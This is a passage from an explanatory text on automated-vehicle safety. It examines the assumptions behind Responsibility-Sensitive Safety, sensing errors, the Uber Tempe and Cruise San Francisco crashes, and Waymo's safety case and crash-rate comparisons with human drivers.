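Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what could cause such a gap. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the study and employed one of its authors, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival. The paper lists many things that can weaken a car's braking without the car detecting it, including overheating, a splash from a puddle, cold tyres and a downhill slope. A car in a tight bend also has less grip left for braking. Weather reports aren't enough to determine the available grip, because it depends on the surface under each tyre during the few seconds of the stop. For example, the front car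 may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

How hard the front car can brake is just as uncertain. Most cars aren't designed to brake at more than 1 g, but owners can fit better brakes and tyres. Even 1 g is well above the 8 m/s² in the example.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. If the cars in the earlier example swap brakes, so that the front car slows at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula gives a negative number, meaning that no gap is necessary. But the rear car gains 0.75 m on the front car during its response time and another 1.1 m before their speeds are equal, so with a gap of less than 1.9 m the cars collide while both are still moving. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. A developer who used the formula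 without that assumption would get a wrong answer, and Koopman and colleagues supply an extra equation to prevent this.

Using the worst value for every quantity would make the formula safe but useless. At 25 m/s, a car on ice needs a gap of more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. Other drivers would not tolerate such a gap on a warm summer day.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They agree that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and that the car behind cannot determine the true value. Higher values make the model more realistic but the driving more timid, so they want regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet roads, snow and ice. Regulators can settle what a driver may assume about others, which matters for blame, but the value they set for a wet road does not change how quickly a particular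 car with worn tyres can stop.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph" or "hill with possible ice". Engineers calculate the worst case within each, and the car switches between them as conditions change. It would switch to a more cautious one before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it had seen no ice. The proof then holds within each small domain, provided the car has chosen the right one. They admit that this leaves some uncertainty, but it gives engineers a specific assumption to monitor. They also suggest that a car might occasionally apply its brakes to check that they still work as expected.

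### Errors in what the car perceives

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive their driving rules for a car with perfect information and treat sensing errors separately. One of their examples shows that even a small sensing error can matter. A car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² at once if the vehicle is in its lane, but needn't brake hard if the vehicle is on the roadside. A position error of five metres, less than 3.5% of the distance, can make the car mistake one case for the other.

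To avoid this kind of mistake, they propose measuring an object's sideways position relative to the lanes rather than to the car. They also want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, to guard against sensing errors in general. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to reach the target of one death per billion hours. That figure depends on the subsystems failing independently, which Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did not do.

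Perception is one of several open problems in Hasuo's review. Another is that each RSS rule applies to one kind of scenario, and there are a huge number of scenarios. It is also hard to prove that a complicated driving program obeys the rules. Hasuo suggests letting that program drive while a simpler module checks the RSS condition. If the car is about to violate the condition, a basic controller takes over and carries out the proper response. In the scenarios that the rules cover, engineers then have to prove things only about the two simple parts. The arrangement resembles Bosch's constraint monitor with a degradation strategy, and it depends on the checking module's measurements.

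### What IEEE 2846 took up

Supporters of RSS wanted standards bodies to use it, and Hasuo singles out their efforts on IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. The version published in 2022 adopts the premise of RSS but does not require its use. For a set of scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) describes the standard as technology-neutral and raises the question of whether developers should allow for a road user who might jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only for behaviour that experience makes foreseeable.

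A developer still has to put numbers on these assumptions. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* offers ways to find values that suit the type of scenario and the road. For the shuttle, someone would have to decide whether a wheelchair rolling at 4 m/s is reasonably foreseeable. An engineer working from national statistics on walking speeds might decide that it isn't, although a hospital porter would say it is.

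### Later tests and adaptations

Researchers have since checked the mathematics of RSS by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the following-distance rule in a theorem prover and derives Python code for simulated cars from it, so that the proof also covers the code. Monitors measure how well the simulation agrees with the model, and any counterexample goes back to the people who wrote the model. This finds errors in the reasoning or the program, but how hard a real car brakes on the road still has to be measured.

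Recorded traffic is one source of realistic numbers. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, infers limits on braking and acceleration from their past trajectories to avoid the excessive caution of fixed values. This is sensible for prediction, where typical behaviour matters most, but it would be riskier for setting a following distance, because the proof needs an upper limit on braking and emergency stops are rare in recordings. If the hardest recorded braking were 6 m/s², the minimum distance in the example would fall to 32 m. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the car behind would hit it at about 18 mph.

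*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate dangerous scenarios for testing other driving software. It considers the cautious RSS distances desirable on the road but unhelpful for finding weaknesses, since a car can often avoid a crash with a smaller gap. It therefore replaces them with distances at the limit of what physics allows, and looks for situations that a car could escape but the tested software does not.

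Delays and missed objects remain a concern in recent work. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the rules to cars that run some driving functions on remote computers. In its example, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay would add 3.2 m to the minimum distance. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using a collision check different from RSS. In one scene, the perception software missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. The braking needed to avoid it reached the study's upper limit of 10 m/s², although a gentle lane change would also have been enough. A following-distance rule could not have helped during those frames, because the software had not detected a vehicle to apply it to.

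### A drone that was too close to the wall

A drone provides a simpler example of the problem of wrong measurements. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a Crazyflie, a miniature drone that had to fly through an apartment by following the walls while staying at least 200 mm from them. Its developers assumed that it would detect walls in time, estimate its own position accurately enough, and turn away from every obstacle it detected.

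The drone repeatedly hit the wall, although the developers found no fault in the program. Flight records showed that the assumption about position was wrong. In one incident, the drone's localisation system reported a distance of 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm. The controller kept the drone on course because 210 is more than 200, and the drone crashed.

Di Placido and colleagues call this a "design illusion", meaning that people keep relying on a failed assumption and are therefore falsely confident in their model. They distinguish it from a bug because the program did what its design required. They build on the Bosch account of deductive gaps, but want developers to classify failed assumptions and record them for later designs. Their scheme is still a concept, which the drone example illustrates but does not test.

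Suppose the developers add a monitor that receives the distance from the localisation system and raises an alarm when it falls below 200 mm. If the localisation system reports 210 mm when the true distance is 190 mm, the monitor raises no alarm. A better program inside the monitor would not help, because the monitor would receive the same number if the true distance were 210 mm. It could detect a controller that ignored the 200 mm limit, but not an error in the distance estimate.

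An independent monitor needs its own sufficiently accurate measurement of the distance, for example from a range sensor pointing at the wall or a camera fixed in the room. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 5 mm, an alarm at any reading below 205 mm catches every distance under 200 mm and causes no false alarms above 210 mm. A sensor with an error of up to 20 mm would need a threshold of 220 mm and could raise false alarms at distances of up to 240 mm.

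With two measurements, the developers can also monitor the assumption directly by raising an alarm whenever the two differ by more than a permitted amount. The alarm can sound while the drone is still half a metre from the wall, but it works only if the measurements don't share a source of error, such as calibration with the same faulty ruler.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the equivalent test for cars. Engineers use RSS to work out which actions are safe according to the car's own perception of the scene, then repeat the calculation with data from a more accurate reference system. If an action is safe only in the first calculation, the car might take it when it should not. This test is practical on a test drive with extra equipment, but cars in ordinary service don't carry a reference system.

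Di Placido and colleagues suggest that the drone's controller should allow for an interval of uncertainty. If the estimate can be wrong by 20 mm, the drone should keep an estimated distance of at least 220 mm. The 20 mm limit is a new assumption, which may also be wrong in a room with reflective surfaces or poor light.

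## The Tempe and San Francisco crashes

The drone's wrong distance estimate sent it into a wall. Failed assumptions in two automated cars had much worse results. A pedestrian died in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and another was seriously injured in San Francisco in October 2023. In Tempe, the developer's software made almost no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. In San Francisco, the car caused part of the harm while carrying out a planned safety response.

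### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet (116 m) from the nearest crosswalk. The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lighting and a 45 mph limit. The times and labels below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

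| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
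| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

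Each time the label changed, the software therefore treated the woman as an object with no past movement. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect some positions, it used the goal for that label to predict that she would move along the lane. She was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then placed her partly in the SUV's lane, as a stationary object, and planned to steer around her. It did not predict that she would be fully in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

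The software also gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label. The missing goal, the unstable label and the discarded positions all contributed to the crash, and fixing any one of them might have prevented it.

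The deductive gap is in the step from "avoid anyone who may enter the SUV's path" to "predict each object's path from what is typical for its label and location".

### The delay before braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

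If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and its later alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds put the SUV about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop, so it could not avoid the woman within its limits. The limit of 5 m/s³ also meant that the brakes would take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Without the software's delay in braking, the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

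After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the second limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph. These estimates leave out the brakes' response time and the extra distance the woman would have walked. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

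### The operator as the last safeguard

The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency brakes that could detect pedestrians. Uber's design switched them off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. The factory brakes avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

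That left the operator, who was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to her phone records. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

Uber had made her job harder in the autumn of 2017 by reducing the crew from two people to one and giving the remaining operator the task of recording unusual events on a tablet. A camera faced the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB cites research from several fields that found people monitor automation poorly and miss more failures when failures are rare. An operator who has watched the software drive well for months is therefore likely to watch it less closely.

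The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their inattention, all of which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture. It also found that the pedestrian had contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

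It is reasonable to list the operator first among the causes, since she could have prevented the crash. But Uber's design also assumed that she would be paying attention, and that assumption failed. The braking delay and the decision to leave the factory brakes off both relied on her attention, which nobody was measuring.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require everyone testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary at the time, and to evaluate each assessment. It asked Arizona to require testers to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit.

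Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph, two employees per car, the factory brakes, and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

| Assumption | Monitor that could have revealed its failure | Constraint that could still have held | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
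| Objects move in the way typical of their label and location | A log of objects that cross a lane when the software has predicted otherwise | The SUV must keep enough room to stop before anything heading for its path, whatever its label | Slow down until the object is clear |
| The operator notices a hazard and takes over in time | A camera that detects where the operator is looking | The SUV must brake hard when a collision is imminent, even if it can only reduce the speed of impact | The factory brakes, and a safe stop when the operator looks away |

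### San Francisco, October 2023

General Motors owned about 79% of Cruise, which ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. After the crash, Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of the technical report redacted. Both firms were working for the company they were investigating, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise provided.

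At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian, when she had just landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

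Exponent's own figures make the second conclusion doubtful. The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, leaving the Cruise car about 2.1 seconds to start braking. A car that braked promptly on detecting a person struck in the next lane could have stopped. Cruise's software predicted the paths of both the woman and the Nissan and compared each with the Cruise car's path, but when planning the car's route it did not consider that the Nissan might hit her.

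### Why the car moved again

Cruise's cars were meant to make an emergency stop if a person was in front of the car at impact. After a side collision, they were meant to respond more mildly by pulling over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The software determined where the collision had occurred from the object's tracked position just before impact.

The woman was lying directly in front of the car. Only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was within view of the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The software located her beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision.

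| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | The traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It would not have needed to move even after a real side collision, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the car's map, so the software did not accept the place where the car had stopped. The car would probably have stayed there if either the collision classification or the map had been correct.

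The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a check on the vehicle's condition detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a mechanical fault, although Exponent found no sign that any hardware had failed. The check was useful because it did not depend on the mistaken object track, but it took about four seconds after the car started moving.

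Pulling over is a degradation strategy with a sensible purpose, since another vehicle may hit a car that stops in traffic. But it is safe only if the car can move without hurting anyone, which is most doubtful just after it has hit a person. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

| Assumption | Monitor that could have revealed its failure | Constraint that could still have held | Fallback |
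|---|---|---|---|
| The last tracked position shows where the car hit the person | A comparison with the side cameras and the wheel speeds | After hitting a person, the car must not move until somebody has established that nobody is underneath | Stay still, switch on the hazard lights and call for help |
| The map shows correctly where the outermost lane ends | A comparison between the map and the lane the sensors detect | The same | Accept the present position if the map and the sensors disagree |

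### What Cruise told the regulators

Regulators could reconsider the pull-over response only if they knew that the car had moved. Before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff at those briefings played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. They did not mention the dragging themselves, because they expected officials to ask about anything they saw. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Reporters saw only a shorter version, which ended before the Cruise car reached the woman.

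Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident without mentioning the Nissan, and the company's leaders concentrated on correcting those stories. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the leaders had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But the firm interviewed no regulators and could not determine which video the California Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department said Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

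Information also moved slowly inside the company. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless found no conclusive evidence that anyone in the leadership knew about the dragging that night. More than a week passed before Cruise interviewed the remote staff who had been in contact with the car. According to interview notes, one of them could see and hear the bumps. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team had seen. A fallback to remote staff depends on what they can see and whether anyone asks them about it.

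The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In a statement about the two reports, Cruise said that one reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at the 3 October meeting. NHTSA opened an investigation, and a safety recall followed. Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Cruise could also be fined $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up, according to Fortune (2024), and had offered to pay $75,000. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees.

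### What the developers could have written down beforehand

Such tables are easy to fill in after a crash. A fairer test is whether the information behind an entry was public or in the developer's records before the crash.

Most of the Tempe entries pass. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. So Uber had prepared its operators for an event that its software had no goal for. The median beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath and four signs directing people to the crosswalk, so the city presumably expected some people to cross at the median.

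The assumption about operators was equally questionable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked the videos only occasionally. The car already had its factory brakes and a camera that could have been used to monitor the operator.

Uber's engineers had decided what the software did after each change of label, even if they did not foresee that the label for a woman pushing a bicycle would keep changing. A constraint that applies to anything heading for the SUV's path doesn't depend on the label. The braking delay is a less clear case, because false alarms are dangerous too. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then driving at no more than 25 mph, so the result does not show what would have happened at 45 mph.

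There was little warning in the fleet's record. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every run covered the full loop. In 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all sites, another vehicle had hit the test car. The operators' encounters with jaywalkers were better evidence about the missing goal than the number of crashes.

No engineer could have been expected to list the exact sequence in San Francisco of a woman thrown from another car, a raised leg and a mislabelled lane. But the more general danger, that a person may be under the car after a collision, was already on record. The NTSB wrote in its 2019 report that the impact in Tempe had pushed the woman under the SUV, which carried her along. She came to rest 75 feet (23 m) further on. Cruise's engineers had also reserved an emergency stop for the most serious collisions,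 so they presumably knew that driving on after one could be dangerous. They could have asked what would happen if the software put a collision in the wrong category.

According to Quinn Emanuel, the San Francisco crash was the first involving a Cruise car to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. That record may have been reassuring about collisions, but it included no earlier case of the car responding to one that had injured a pedestrian. More driving would have been a slow way to find out how it would respond.

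Even where the information existed, someone would have had to pick it out from thousands of other possible concerns and accept the drawbacks of acting on it. A car that stays still after hitting anyone will sometimes block a lane after harmless contact, perhaps in front of an ambulance. Cruise would have had to accept such blockages before any of its cars had dragged a person.

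## Waymo's safety case and its record on the road

Waymo ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Cruise and has since become by far the larger operator. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It has published an outline of its safety case and a detailed crash record, so outsiders can compare at least part of the argument made before release with what happened afterwards.

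### The structure of the argument

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is that the service carries no unreasonable risk. It covers the car and the rest of the taxi service, including dispatching, roadside help and the remote staff, who give a car information and directions when it requests help but do not drive it.

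Waymo divides the possible sources of harm into three layers:

- Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placing of the sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet among other people, such as a stranger getting into a car.

For each layer, Waymo needs acceptance criteria, which define an acceptable level of risk, and a measurable target for each criterion. Favarò and colleagues say this scheme assumes that Waymo can find a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards, define useful measurements for each kind of hazard, and tell when its set of criteria is complete. The first assumption is the hardest to defend in an open context. Waymo has a process for finding unknown hazards, which it calls "discovery", but no such process can show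 that it has found them all.

To look for holes in the criteria for driving behaviour, Waymo sorts them along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is working normally or with a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to averages

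If every criterion concerned the car's response to other people's mistakes, for example, the second dimension would show that none of them covered conflicts the car starts itself. The last dimension matters because a fleet can average very few crashes per million miles and still do the same dangerous thing every time it meets a certain situation.

Waymo also assesses the credibility of the case. Its staff ask whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the top claim. They also ask how rigorous the evidence is and how much of the problem it covers. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge Leveson's concern that developers tend to write safety cases after the fact and fill them with favourable findings. In response, Waymo has the case written by a team that did not develop or run the tests, and another reviewer checks it for bias, though the team and the reviewer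 are both internal to the company.

### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its system may carry passengers.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the target |
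| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
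| Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it should not |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How well the tests cover situations likely to injure someone badly |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
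| Risk management | Which individual risks remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New dangers from cars in service, and whether to suspend the service |

Several of these criteria measure more than the number of crashes. The model driver in the fourth criterion is unimpaired and always watches the conflict, so it sets a stricter standard than the average motorist. Under the high-severity criterion, Waymo tracks how quickly it discovers new situations with a high potential for injury. A falling rate suggests that fewer remain to be found, but it could also mean that Waymo keeps searching in the same places.

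Three tiers of staff take part in the decision. The owner of each method reports on how the new version performed and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or changes it. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result.

The board can also attach conditions. It may leave dense fog out of the operational design domain, release the software to a few cars first, or cap the miles driven in each city. Suppose Waymo expects a new version to have one serious crash per 100 million miles, but the true rate is ten. The expected number of serious crashes in the first million miles is still only 0.1. A cap limits the harm from the wrong prediction, but there would probably be no serious crash in those miles to reveal the mistake. The board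 therefore needs more frequent signals, such as hard braking or near misses.

The board judges the twelve results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into one number. No criterion formally outranks the others, though single events have blocked or restricted releases in the past.

Much of what an outsider would need to check that judgement is private. The 2023 paper describes itself as a methods paper and does not contain the safety case. The 2025 paper leaves out the targets and numerical benchmarks, though Waymo has published examples of how it sets some of them. In the terms of the Bosch analysis, Waymo has published the headings of its quality criteria without most of their contents, so a reader can't tell whether a given version passed easily, passed narrowly, or missed some targets and went into service anyway.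 Waymo may still have shared more detail than any autonomous vehicle company had before, as it claimed when it announced the criteria (Waymo, 2025).

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The crash record is much more open. An early comparison covering 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A peer-reviewed successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that this study found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

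Waymo continues to update the comparison on *Safety Impact*, a public data page that covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because about 32% of those involving human drivers are never reported to the police.

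| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals, based on a Poisson distribution, account for chance in Waymo's count but not for error in the human benchmark rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

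The bottom row needs particular care because it contains only three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If late reports added three more serious crashes, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which would still be a large improvement.

Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own, and Waymo groups them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles that the zero-failure formula requires, but it spans many software versions, and city streets differ from the average American road.

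The results vary by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, against an expected 65. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. There were 88 of these, against an expected 169.

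Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and the other driver probably caused most of the front-to-rear ones. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a separate finding that Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. But a car that brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it may contribute to a crash without being at fault, and a count of crashes can't show how often that happens.

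### Disputes about the benchmark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, counting only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

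The two sources agree less well on individual cities.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result in the last column rests on a small sample. The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because it is the best among these cities in Waymo's figures and one of the weakest in the independent study. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and the human benchmark also has a large effect. Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles for its cars in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, against human benchmarks of 1.95 and 6.71. Its cars therefore compare better with human drivers in San Francisco mainly because the benchmark there is more than three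 times as high.

Streetsblog USA suggests that the lower figure from IIHS may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If a city's police record fewer minor crashes, its human drivers will appear safer than they are. Waymo's adjustment for location could instead make human drivers appear more dangerous than they are. But the San Francisco benchmark would have to be ten times too high for Waymo's injury rate there to equal the human one, and an error of that size seems unlikely.

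One can test the correction for unreported crashes the same way. Without it, the human injury rate falls by about a third and Waymo's overall reduction drops from 82% to 74%. So the correction affects the size of the reduction but not the conclusion that the cars have had fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. To account for this, an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with recent models that have modern driver assistance. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars. The reductions compared with all drivers were only slightly larger, at 88% and 92%.

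Streetsblog USA raises a more basic objection, that the human standard is far too low because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The crash statistics do not resolve this objection because they compare Waymo with that average, and nobody has a record of crashes per million miles for careful drivers alone. Waymo's collision avoidance tests do use a model of an attentive driver, but Waymo runs them before release and does not publish the pass marks.

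The results also apply only where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the data come from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. A low injury rate in Phoenix is weak evidence of safety on a snowy mountain road or the hospital loop.

Crash rates for other companies are missing because federal rules require operators of automated cars to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company provides its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of an operator's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars are relatively good at intersections. But the mix doesn't show whether they crash more often overall.

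### Stopped school buses

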